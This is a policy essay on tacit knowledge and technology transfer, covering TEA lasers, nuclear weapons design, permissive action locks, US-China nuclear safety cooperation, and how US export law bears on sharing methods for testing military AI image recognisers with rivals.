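A foreign test office with every manual and report it wanted might still lack skills that nobody has written down. The chemist Michael Polanyi called such skills tacit knowledge. He summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. Cyclists, for example, can't explain balance well enough for a beginner to learn it by reading.

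Polanyi also had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science and thought only people who had done research could understand and manage it. His motive doesn't make the idea wrong, but better evidence comes from people who have tried to repeat others' work.

### A laser that nobody could build from papers

In 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing scientists at seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it the year before, after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Yet Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had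 learned through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved from a laboratory with a working laser.

In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described a detail that a laser's circuit diagram doesn't show, which is how long a wire should be. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has too much inductance, which slows changes in the current. People working from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode.

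Written instructions could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory was given equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and it could not make the electrodes. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly from templates, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Some of the failures occurred because scientists were withholding information from competitors. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article was "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Secrecy is a separate barrier from tacit knowledge, and authors can remove it by publishing more. The length of a wire is also easy to write down once somebody has noticed that it matters. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and part numbers, but an American laboratory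 trying to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the measurements. Collins did not rule out somebody one day succeeding from publications alone.

A builder could tell when a TEA laser worked, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Harry Collins then studied early gravitational-wave detectors and found that physicists could not agree on whether one worked, because they disagreed about whether it should be detecting anything. Pinch (2013), in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins*, sees a tension between these two sides of Collins's work. The idea of tacit knowledge assumes a real skill that some people have and others lack, but in a dispute scientists may have to agree among themselves who has it.

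Testing an image recogniser is often more like the second case. When an attack fails because the tester made a mistake, as Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one model did, a test office might not realise that it lacks a skill.

### Could the world forget how to build a nuclear weapon?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and concluded that the designers' skill could disappear if nobody practised it. In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, they argue that people resuming the work after a long gap would have to reinvent much of it, even with detailed records.

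The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but one said the programs accounted for 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. They considered a prediction good if the explosion was within 25% of the expected size. A newcomer with the right scientific background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and gave up.

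The history of nuclear weapons offers some support. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, even with the help of scientists who had worked on the American project.

MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections themselves. Some designers wanted to prevent a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to say that computers and documents could not replace experience. The Soviet Union and Britain also had to produce plutonium, so the delays do not measure how hard the design was. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded. Livermore, a second American laboratory, had access to the first one's documents, and its first two bombs failed badly, but it had deliberately chosen an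 unusual design.

Livermore later asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified material, and they produced a design, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. This suggests that people can learn a lot from documents, but the physicists did not have to build the weapon, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building.

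The designers' judgement has become even more important for assurance since the United States stopped testing its nuclear weapons. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* reports that senior managers at the weapons laboratories say the stockpile's reliability ultimately rests on expert judgement, even though the laboratories have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

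The Pentagon could lose some of its own assurance skill if such skill fades without practice. The 2025 cuts at its operational test office may have removed knowledge that the published manuals don't contain.

### Why weapons are hard to copy

*Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (Alexander 1982), a RAND study written for a US National Academy of Sciences panel on scientific communication and national security, divides scientific information into theory, knowledge of what others are working on, know-how, and equipment. Soviet scientists were strong in theory and weakest in equipment. Alexander describes know-how as "what does not get into the journals" and says that passing it on takes personal contact and often hard work by both sides. Governments can therefore control it more easily than theory.

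Alexander's examples include the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber and later attempts to copy American computer chips. Copying usually took years, and the engineers said it set back their own research by almost as long, though Alexander thinks they may have been making excuses for lagging behind the Americans.

Soviet weapons designers also had strong incentives to avoid untried technology, so a published idea could reach them without changing any weapon. But publications sometimes helped in unexpected ways. The physicist Leonid Rudakov claimed that his beam fusion programme got full funding after an American magazine mentioned him by name. Alexander heard this second-hand, and his study was a quick synthesis of earlier research. He warned that little was known about how science becomes useful products in any country.

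The importance of personal contact can be a reason to restrict it. Phillips (1986), in *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quotes Alexander to argue that visiting Soviet scientists were learning things they could not have read. Phillips's example is a researcher who studied fuel-air explosives at the University of Michigan in the 1970s and kept working on such weapons at home. This shows that the researcher had an opportunity to learn from the visit, but not how much he learned. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has since applied the idea of tacit knowledge to nuclear safety.

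Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that they are harder to copy than before, despite globalisation and cyber espionage. They compare Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to match American stealth fighters. Mauro Gilli said in an interview (Gady, 2019, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*) that China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent over $20 billion on them in the previous decade. He said its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers could not work out why.

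Political scientists objected that a determined government will find a way. Gilli replied that some production methods take long experience to master, however determined the government is. He also said that earlier predictions of imminent drone wars looked "surreal" in hindsight, but drones have since become central to the war in Ukraine, so his argument seems to fit jet engines better than cheap drones.

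The Gillis' argument also fits software less well, because writing a program doesn't require manufacturing skills such as casting turbine blades. But their warning that a perfect component can fail because of the part next to it still applies. A rival could copy an American image recogniser exactly, connect it to a different camera and get much worse results.

### What a tester learns by doing

Testers have to learn which failures matter. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 questions a month for each weapon system about whether a nick or scratch on a component was serious. Discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, so the designers used their judgement.

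A drone tester has a similar task. Suppose the recogniser labels 20 buses as trucks. Twelve of the pictures come from one morning when the lens was dirty, five show buses half hidden by trees, and three show buses in plain view on a clear day. All 20 mistakes count equally towards the error rate, but an experienced tester might worry most about the last three, because they have no obvious explanation.

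Testers also learn to suspect good results. One weapons designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that several models could explain the same test, and that one could be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances". Similarly, an image recogniser may pass a test by treating snow as a sign of a truck. Testers can use DataEval to look for such a link, but only if somebody thought to record which pictures contain snow.

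Knowing when to stop a programme may be the hardest skill. Suppose a bad recogniser has a 10% chance of passing its acceptance test by luck. Its developers make a small change after each failure and try again with new pictures, but none of the changes helps. The chance that it passes at least once in five attempts is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Anyone can learn this arithmetic from a book. Judging whether the latest change was a real improvement is harder, and telling a general that the programme should end is harder still. Telling the general takes authority as well as experience, and a foreign adviser can't supply that authority.

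Nobody appears to have done a study like Collins's for AI testing, comparing offices that had only the manuals with offices that also had help from experienced people. The argument that AI assurance depends on tacit knowledge therefore rests mainly on analogies with lasers, bombs and aircraft.

### What code and AI agents change

Former US Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen", a line Andrea and Mauro Gilli quoted in War on the Rocks. But software is written down, so when researchers publish an attack with its code, a reader in China can run the same program as a reader in California. The code also contains many details that the paper leaves out, such as how the researchers prepared their pictures.

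Machines have replaced tacit skills before. Dennis writes that PCR, a method for copying DNA, originally needed a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, but laboratories can now buy a machine for it. Public test tools similarly reduce the tacit skill needed to attack image recognisers.

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that bought equipment makes it easier to build a nuclear bomb, but they doubt that it removes the need for skill. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs for its nuclear project and still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people. Iraq also had trouble enriching uranium, a physical problem that an engineer running a test program doesn't have.

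AI agents weaken the barrier further, because they can now reproduce research and write large programs. A team without expert help has to rediscover missing details by trial and error, and agents make the trials much faster. Suppose one in 50 ways of setting up an attack works. A researcher who tries two a week would take about six months on average to find it, while agents that try 50 a day would take one day. An agent can also draw on code and discussions by thousands of engineers, so it may suggest a detail that no single paper mentions.

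This kind of search depends on recognising success. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asked AI agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The best agent in the original study scored 21%, which newer models have since surpassed. The papers' authors helped write detailed lists of what a correct reproduction must include. A test office assessing a new recogniser, however, has no such list, and drawing one up is part of the skill it needs.

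The table gives rough judgements of what code and agents can replace:

| Know-how | Example | How much code and AI agents replace |
|---|---|---|
| Details missing from a paper | How to set up the search for a pattern | Most of it |
| Which instructions matter | Whether a patch must be printed precisely | Much of it in simulation, less in outdoor trials |
| When a result is misleading | A failed attack that looks like robustness | Some; agents can run extra checks, but someone must decide which are enough |
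| Which failures matter | Three clear buses among 20 mistakes | Some; it also depends on the mission |
| When to stop a programme | A fifth attempt at the acceptance test | Little; it requires authority |

The last three are also the hardest to learn from a manual, though a rival can learn them from its own trials. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a nuclear weapons programme but probably doesn't stop it, and the same is probably true of an air force learning to test its drones. AI agents will shorten the delay most where the work can be done on a computer, and less where testers have to fly the drone, wait for bad weather and find out what went wrong.

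An experiment could show how much experience still matters. Experienced testers could hide faults in a recogniser and in its test data. Newcomers with the Pentagon's manual, the public tools and AI agents would then look for the faults, as would a second group of experienced testers. If the newcomers found as many faults as the second group, there would be much less reason to think that a rival could learn something important from official exchanges between testers.

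## How the United States shared nuclear safety ideas with rivals

American officials have faced a similar choice several times since the 1960s, when deciding whether to help another nuclear-armed state prevent accidents, thefts and unauthorised launches. Much of the argument was about the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon.

### A lock on a bomb

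Soldiers can guard a locked weapon and load it onto an aircraft, but they can't arm it until someone with authority sends the code. According to Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist at Columbia University, the lock protects against enemies, terrorists and disloyal or coerced American troops, but the original worry was America's allies, because the United States was keeping nuclear weapons with NATO forces in Europe. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, describe fears of "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to fit locks. On 6 June 1962 he signed a secret order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (White House, 1962), committing the government to buy locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American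 forces.

The early locks were simple electromechanical devices with short codes. A thief who could try one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes within 28 hours. A six-digit code would take up to 116 days, and a lock that disables the weapon after a few wrong guesses makes guessing almost hopeless. Later American locks had longer codes and limits on guessing.

A thief might also try to bypass the lock by rewiring the weapon, so designers put later locks deep inside the warhead. Bellovin quotes one designer who compared bypassing a lock to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. An American could tell a rival in one sentence that a weapon should have a coded lock, but explaining how to build one that nobody can bypass would mean discussing how the warhead works.

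### Telling the Soviet Union in public

The Saturday Evening Post, a popular American magazine, ran an article on the idea of locks on nuclear weapons in 1961, before Kennedy signed his secret order. In December 1962, six months after the order, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. The subject came up with Soviet participants in 1963, at a meeting in Chicago and at a conference of Pugwash, an international network of scientists and public figures who try to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

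McNaughton shared the idea deliberately, through an open channel. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could destroy an American city, so the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union locked its weapons too. The speech needed no agreement, and no Soviet official had to ask for help or admit to a weakness. Sharing the idea also posed little risk to the United States, because a thief who knows that a weapon has a lock still needs the code.

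The speech's effect on the Soviet Union is less certain. Soviet weapons later had locks, but only indirect evidence links them to American disclosures. Soviet leaders had their own reasons for wanting tight control over their generals, and their engineers could easily have thought of a combination lock themselves. The idea was available through the speech and the meetings, and some Soviet scientists probably heard it.

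### Ding's theory

Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer* tries to explain why such sharing sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A simple safety device can cross a border as a general concept, which a speech or a magazine can convey. A complex one depends on tacit knowledge, so engineers from the two countries have to meet regularly. They also need enough trust to discuss problems without giving away their designs. Ding compares four cases:

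| Country | What was at issue | Contact between engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple early locks | Occasional meetings | The United States shared the concept |
| China, 1990s | Complex later locks | Visits, but no regular work on weapon safety | No locks |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods of keeping warheads safe and secure | Regular exchange between laboratories | The United States shared methods |
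| Pakistan, after 2001 | Complex later locks | Very little | No locks, but other help with security |

Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security rules beforehand and discussed procedures and general techniques rather than particular designs.

The United States and Russia were also closer in nuclear experience than the United States and China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that American and Russian scientists worked as peers. Hecker directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and first visited its Russian counterpart in 1992. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. China had carried out only about 45, so it had more to learn and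 less to offer.

### Why China never got the locks

Staff from American laboratories made at least nine trips to China between 1990 and 1999. In June 1990 a group of five visited Lop Nur, the Chinese nuclear test site, although their hosts knew that three of them had ties to American intelligence analysis. A Chinese delegation toured the three main American weapons laboratories in February 1994, and Hecker took four colleagues to the headquarters of China's weapons programme that October.

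In Ding's account, a Chinese request for help with locks went unanswered. Hecker describes another such request, which Chinese specialists at Lop Nur made in 1982 to Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos who was visiting as a private citizen. Agnew took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and it counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as a state that already had them.

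By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues had concluded in a paper for the Energy Department that China relied on careful handling of its warheads rather than safe design. The warheads apparently were not one-point safe. A one-point safe warhead will not produce a significant nuclear explosion if its conventional explosive accidentally detonates at any single point. China's warheads also did not seem to use insensitive explosives, which are harder to set off by accident. Hecker's Chinese hosts were particularly interested in working on weapon safety, and he recommended it as one of four subjects for cooperation.

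The State Department limited the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Hecker writes that most of Washington was worried about espionage and about China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The limits on the programme largely cut the Americans off from China's weapons designers. A senior Chinese official later told Hecker that only about 100 of the weapons programme's 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks.

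In 1999 a House committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. China then ended contact with the American laboratories. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons agency, tried to restart it a few years later. The Chinese general in charge first wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial.

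This history is consistent with Ding's theory, but politics explains it at least as well. The officials who didn't want to give China safety technology also restricted meetings between engineers, so the lack of contact may have been a result of their refusal rather than a cause of it. The 1982 request failed before anyone found out whether American engineers could pass on the necessary skill. In Russia's case, politics favored helping. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its weapons and nuclear material would be lost or stolen, and they paid for contact between the laboratories because they wanted to help.

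Four cases are too few to separate the two explanations, especially because contact and political will usually occurred together. A better test would be a case where two governments wanted to share a complex device but their engineers had never met. If the transfer succeeded, contact would matter less than Ding believes.

Hecker thinks contact mattered. He wanted to begin with basic science because it would build the trust needed for talks on weapon safety. But he is defending a programme that he helped to create and that critics blamed for espionage, so he has a reason to stress what was lost when it ended.

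In 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought that Russia might already have helped China with locks. Hecker later reviewed Russian publications and found that Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories had been working together since 1992. The publications describe joint work mainly on weapons science rather than safety, so they only slightly support the suggestion. If Russia did help, the American refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn about Chinese weapons.

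### What China learned instead

The contacts still taught China a lot, though not about locks. Hecker believes Chinese scientists were more interested in how American laboratories worked than in any particular secret. Scientists who had trained in the United States went home more rigorous about running experiments and checking computer programs against the results. China later rebuilt its weapons programme as a system of scientific laboratories that resembles the American one.

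An air force needs very similar habits to test its image recognisers. Hecker's account therefore supports the claim that people learn things from contact that they cannot learn from papers. It also gives critics of contact an argument, because the same habits helped China maintain and modernise its nuclear weapons without test explosions.

Safety and military performance were hard to separate in the weapons themselves. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety. Citing research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, Hecker writes that China's last series of tests led to lighter, smaller and safer warheads. China claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosives only in the final test, in July 1996. Smaller warheads make it easier to fit several on one missile, so a foreign adviser who had helped with these tests to improve safety would also have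 helped China threaten more targets.

Cooperation on guarding nuclear material lasted longer because it moved to China's civilian institutes. The Americans had lost the contacts who could have told them how far the benefits spread, and Hecker's account is inconsistent. He writes in one place that nobody is sure how much the weapons sites adopted, and in another that the cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites.

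### Would safer weapons be kept at higher readiness?

RAND reports that American officials withheld locks from Pakistan because they feared it would keep its weapons closer to readiness once it had better control over their launch, and that the overall risk would rise. A country without locks can protect its weapons by storing the warheads apart from the missiles, as many analysts believed Pakistan did. Locks would make it safer to keep the weapons assembled, so Pakistan might do so more often. The extra exposure could outweigh the added safety, as it could with drones that fly more often once commanders trust them.

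America's own experience partly supports this fear. Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies because the weapons were not secure enough. The plan to fit them with locks removed that obstacle, so more weapons could go to bases abroad, though each one was harder to misuse.

However, a rival that is refused help may still raise its readiness. Hecker describes China as moving from a small, simple nuclear force to a large, advanced one with greater readiness, although the United States never gave it locks. A government that wants its weapons ready may accept the risk of accidents or develop its own safeguards. The objection is strongest when fear of accidents is the main thing holding the rival back, which an outsider may find hard to judge.

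Pakistan also had reasons to refuse, as its officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. The United States instead provided about $100 million in other assistance, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. An air force would have the same worry about using a rival's software to test its own drones, though it could at least inspect the code if the software were open source.

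### Early locks and later locks in AI

The US National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, compared AI safety with the nuclear locks in its 2021 final report. It recommended that the United States discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and China, and work with allies on standards for developing, testing and using AI-enabled weapons. RAND made the comparison again in 2025, arguing that a lack of earlier engagement impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan even though circumstances tended to favour sharing. It therefore argues that American AI experts should get to know their Chinese counterparts before there is anything urgent to share.

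Nobody appears to have classified AI assurance methods by whether they resemble the early lock or the later ones, but some clearly resemble the early lock. One is the rule that testers should withhold a set of pictures from the developer. Another is the rule that they should compare an optimised camouflage pattern with an ordinary one before blaming the optimisation for a recogniser's mistakes. A rival's testers could adopt either rule after hearing it once, and an American who explained it would reveal nothing about American drones. The closest equivalent is a lock that stops a drone from firing until it receives an authorised code.

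Other methods are more like the later lock. A tester needs experience of attacks that failed for other reasons to judge whether a failed attack shows that a recogniser is robust. An engineer who builds a monitor to detect when the recogniser is outside its proper conditions has to fit that monitor to a particular camera, model and aircraft. An American would struggle to teach either skill well without discussing real drones and their faults.

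Released software fits neither group. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is complicated, but a Chinese engineer can install it without meeting its developers. For AI, then, sharing complex work requires regular contact only when the difficult part can't be put into code. The later nuclear locks couldn't be shared as code because they were hardware inside secret warheads.

The comparison with nuclear locks also makes sharing look safer than it is. A lock may encourage a government to keep a bomb ready, but it doesn't make the bomb more destructive, so McNaughton could describe the locks in public without making a rival's bombs more destructive. A good test helps engineers improve a recogniser, which then finds more trucks as well as mistaking fewer buses for trucks.

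If the harder methods do need regular contact, the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that contact to last. Hecker's programme had supporters in two administrations but never recovered from the events of 1999. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but competition between them has since derailed official engagement on the subject, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks. In July 2026, experts from both countries met at the centre for unofficial talks.

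## How US law treats published research, and publication as a way to share

In 1962 an American official told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks in a public speech. Other officials later refused to help China with the locks privately. US law similarly treats publishing AI assurance research differently from privately helping a foreign military use it. A professor can usually publish a method for testing image recognisers without asking the government, but an engineer who wanted to show a Chinese test squadron how to use it on a drone would probably need a licence that the State Department has a policy of refusing.

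### Directive 189

President Reagan set the basic policy in September 1985, after a dispute about Soviet access to American science. The *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), better known as National Security Decision Directive 189, covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production.

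The policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, the government is to classify the research. Each agency has to decide whether to do so before it awards a grant, and has to review its grants periodically afterwards. A Pentagon official who fears that a robustness test will help China's air force is supposed to classify the project, rather than fund it as open research and later ask the professor not to publish.

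The directive is presidential policy, not an act of Congress, so a later president could replace it. It also allows restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide for, and export controls are based on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the time, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole that could let the administration reassert control. But the Pentagon reaffirmed the policy in 2010, when Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, wrote that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" for controlling fundamental research for security reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Carter made the same exception for statutes.

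### Two sets of export rules

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) mainly cover civilian technology, including much that also has military uses. They generally stop applying to unclassified information once it is public. Under section 734.7 (*Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations), information is published if people can get it without restriction from places such as a library, an open conference or a website. The section also lets authors send unpublished manuscripts, datasets and algorithms to co-authors, editors and reviewers abroad, if they intend to make the material public once a journal accepts it. A reviewer in Beijing can therefore lawfully read an American paper on fooling image recognisers months before most American testers see it.

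Section 734.8 of the export rules from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers unpublished research. The section, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts results that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A sponsor may check a draft to protect a patent or its own trade secrets. But if the researchers agree that the government can refuse permission to publish, or can keep foreigners off the project, the results lose the exemption until those restrictions end. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist doesn't count as a restriction.

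The exemption covers a project's results but not its inputs. If the Pentagon lends a university controlled radar measurements of military trucks, those measurements remain controlled.

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and related technical data, which includes information required to design, build, test or repair them. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade regulations, gives the definitions. Technical data excludes general principles commonly taught in universities and anything in the public domain. However, the ITAR definition of the public domain is narrower than the EAR definition of published:

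| Question | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Does posting on a public website count? | Yes | Not on the list |
| Does an open conference count? | Yes, in any country | Yes, in the United States |
| Whose fundamental research qualifies? | Any organisation's | That of accredited US universities and colleges |
| Does a government agency's approval for public release count? | Not needed if the author is free to publish | Yes, once the information is released |

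The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* explains that making ITAR technical data public requires one of the means listed in ITAR or explicit authorisation from the State Department. The holder can't remove the controls simply by deciding to share the data with everyone. Under the EAR, anyone can publish unless they are bound by another restriction, such as a confidentiality agreement.

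### When a conversation is an export

Under BIS's *Export* (2016), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export." *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, a national laboratory in California, gives examples such as letting a visitor read a specification, discussing it aloud and giving hands-on training.

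The EAR and ITAR identify the country of export differently. Suppose a Chinese-born engineer becomes a Canadian citizen and then works in California on a temporary visa. Under the EAR, telling the engineer about an export-controlled test counts as an export to Canada, the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Under ITAR, it counts as an export to every country where the engineer has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident, including China.

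Whether an export under the EAR requires a licence depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. ITAR is much stricter towards China. Section 126.1, as FindLaw reproduced it in January 2025, includes China among the countries to which the United States has a policy of denying exports of weapons, technical data and related services. Even a proposal to transfer them needs approval.

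### The university's test

Suppose a university team with a Pentagon grant develops a new robustness test. The test program tries thousands of paint patterns on simulated trucks, then reports which ones make an image recogniser fail and whether ordinary paint jobs are just as effective at causing failures.

If the grant leaves the team free to publish, the test is fundamental research and exempt from export licensing. Military funding alone doesn't end the exemption. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on the Pentagon-funded test, and the professor can email the draft and code to a colleague in Beijing, without a licence. The team can also publish without government approval. The grant may still limit whom the team can work with, even if the export rules don't.

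If the contract lets the Pentagon block publication, the team's results are no longer exempt, and explaining them to the Chinese student may require a licence. Virginia Tech's *Guidance on Fundamental Research* warns its researchers that they forfeit their fundamental-research status if they accept such controls, and that the project may then need a security plan and training for everyone involved. The team needs the Pentagon's permission to publish, and once it has that permission, the results are exempt again.

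Breaking a promise to a sponsor may be a separate offence from breaking export rules. The 2011 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, since replaced, gave the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not have broken the export rules but could have brought penalties under other laws.

A team can also lose the exemption by choosing to keep its code secret and license it to companies. The code may then become subject to the EAR, and the team could need a licence to send it to a Chinese company, even though it could have published the same code without one.

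### The engineer's procedure

A government engineer has written an unclassified procedure for testing an armed drone. It sets out how high to fly, which decoys to place and how many buses the drone's recogniser may mislabel as trucks. The procedure is ITAR technical data because it is information required for testing a weapon.

The engineer can't simply hand the procedure to a Chinese delegation. A written directive from the Pentagon would normally exempt such a disclosure from licensing, but that exemption doesn't extend to embargoed countries, according to eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (1993). Government employees acting officially have a separate exemption, and section 126.1 preserves part of it even for those countries. But paragraph (d) of the rule, eCFR's *Transfers by or for the United States Government*, excludes any export inconsistent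 with US arms embargoes. The engineer would therefore need both an exception to the embargo and the Pentagon's approval to disclose the procedure to a foreign government.

Another obstacle is a law that Congress passed in 1999 after accusations of Chinese nuclear espionage. It bars the Defense Secretary from authorising exchanges with the Chinese armed forces that would "create a national security risk" by exposing them to certain kinds of advanced American practice, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Why Caution Is Needed in Military Contacts with China*. Zhou (2015), a retired Chinese officer writing as an honorary fellow of the army's Academy of Military Science, counted 12 restricted areas, including surveillance and reconnaissance, which the drone does when it films vehicles. Zhou considered the law uniquely damaging to relations between the two armed forces. The Congressional Research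 Service (2006) reported that Admiral Fallon, then the American commander in the Pacific, had raised the question of loosening it.

To publish the procedure, the engineer submits it for review. If the Pentagon approves it for unlimited release, it can enter the public domain and ITAR no longer controls it. The reviewers might first require the engineer to remove the details of the drone.

| Knowledge | Needed to give it to China directly | Needed to publish it |
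|---|---|---|
| University test, team free to publish | No export licence | No government approval |
| University test, Pentagon can block publication | Possibly a licence | The Pentagon's permission |
| Government test procedure for a weapon | An exception to the embargo and approval to disclose it | Approval for public release |

If the procedure were classified, the Pentagon would have to declassify it before publication.

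### The case for publishing

The US government can apparently publish its own material lawfully even when it can't share it directly with China. Suppose the Pentagon wants Chinese testers to adopt its rule about withholding some pictures from developers. A private briefing would run into the arms embargo and the 1999 law, and Chinese officers would have to be willing to attend. If the Pentagon publishes the rule, nobody needs a licence, and China needn't sign an agreement or admit that its own tests are poor. The Pentagon has published this rule in its manual on operational tests of AI, although there is no sign that it did so for China's benefit.

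Read literally, the rules might let the Pentagon share technical data with China without publishing it. Section 125.4 exempts data that an agency has approved for public release, even if nobody has published it, and this is the only exemption in that section that extends to China. On that reading, an official could give approved pages to a Chinese delegation before anyone else had seen them. But section 126.1 has its own list of exemptions that still apply under the embargo, and FindLaw's copy of that list doesn't include the one from section 125.4. Publishing first would be safer, because ITAR doesn't control information in the public domain.

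### What publication can't do

The need for approval seriously limits what an agency can share by publishing. Reviewers have to assume that every hostile government and armed group will read whatever they release, so they should reject a procedure that would be acceptable in Chinese hands but dangerous in North Korean ones. The law lets the Pentagon release an approved procedure to everyone, including China, but makes it very hard to share a procedure with China alone.

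How much the wider audience matters depends on what is published. The rule about withholding pictures is useful only to people who build or buy recognisers, so an armed group with a few trucks would gain nothing from it. A list of paint patterns that fool common recognisers would be useful to anyone who can paint a truck. Publication therefore suits the rule much better than the list. The rule is also the kind that a Chinese test office could most easily have thought of itself.

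Publication also leaves out most of the help an experienced tester could give. ITAR controls "defense services", which include helping foreigners design, test or use weapons. The definition covers foreign weapons as well as American ones, so helping a Chinese squadron test its own drone could count as a defense service. It can also cover training foreign forces, even through publications, though a journal article written for everyone is hard to describe as training for the Chinese army.

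It is less clear whether advice counts as a defence service if everything in it is already public. The definition lists supplying controlled technical data separately from assistance, which suggests that assistance can count even if it includes no such data. But section 125.1 exempts public-domain information from ITAR's controls. An American who answered general questions after a conference talk would have a good argument that no licence was needed, but a poor one if they had spent a week helping Chinese officers fit the published test to their drone.

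If practical experience matters most, the law restricts the more valuable knowledge and lets Americans share the rest freely. The rules limit sharing experience even with allies. One exemption lets American companies send some technical data to NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Sweden when the Pentagon asks for bids, but it excludes design methodology, which includes "lessons learned".

Finally, a government that only publishes learns nothing in return. American visitors in the 1990s learned from their Chinese hosts that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe, which they couldn't have learned by publishing papers. A government that publishes a test procedure doesn't find out whether Chinese testers read or understood it, or what they already knew. It could learn some of this by inviting Chinese officials to discuss the published text. The discussion would still have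 to avoid anything the 1999 law prohibits and anything that amounted to help with a particular weapon.

### Could the government stop researchers publishing code?

Someone who regards open research as a leak might want to remove robustness tests from the publication exemption. The EAR already exclude some published encryption software from that exemption, along with online files ready to load into a machine that makes guns. But a similar rule for a professor's code might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

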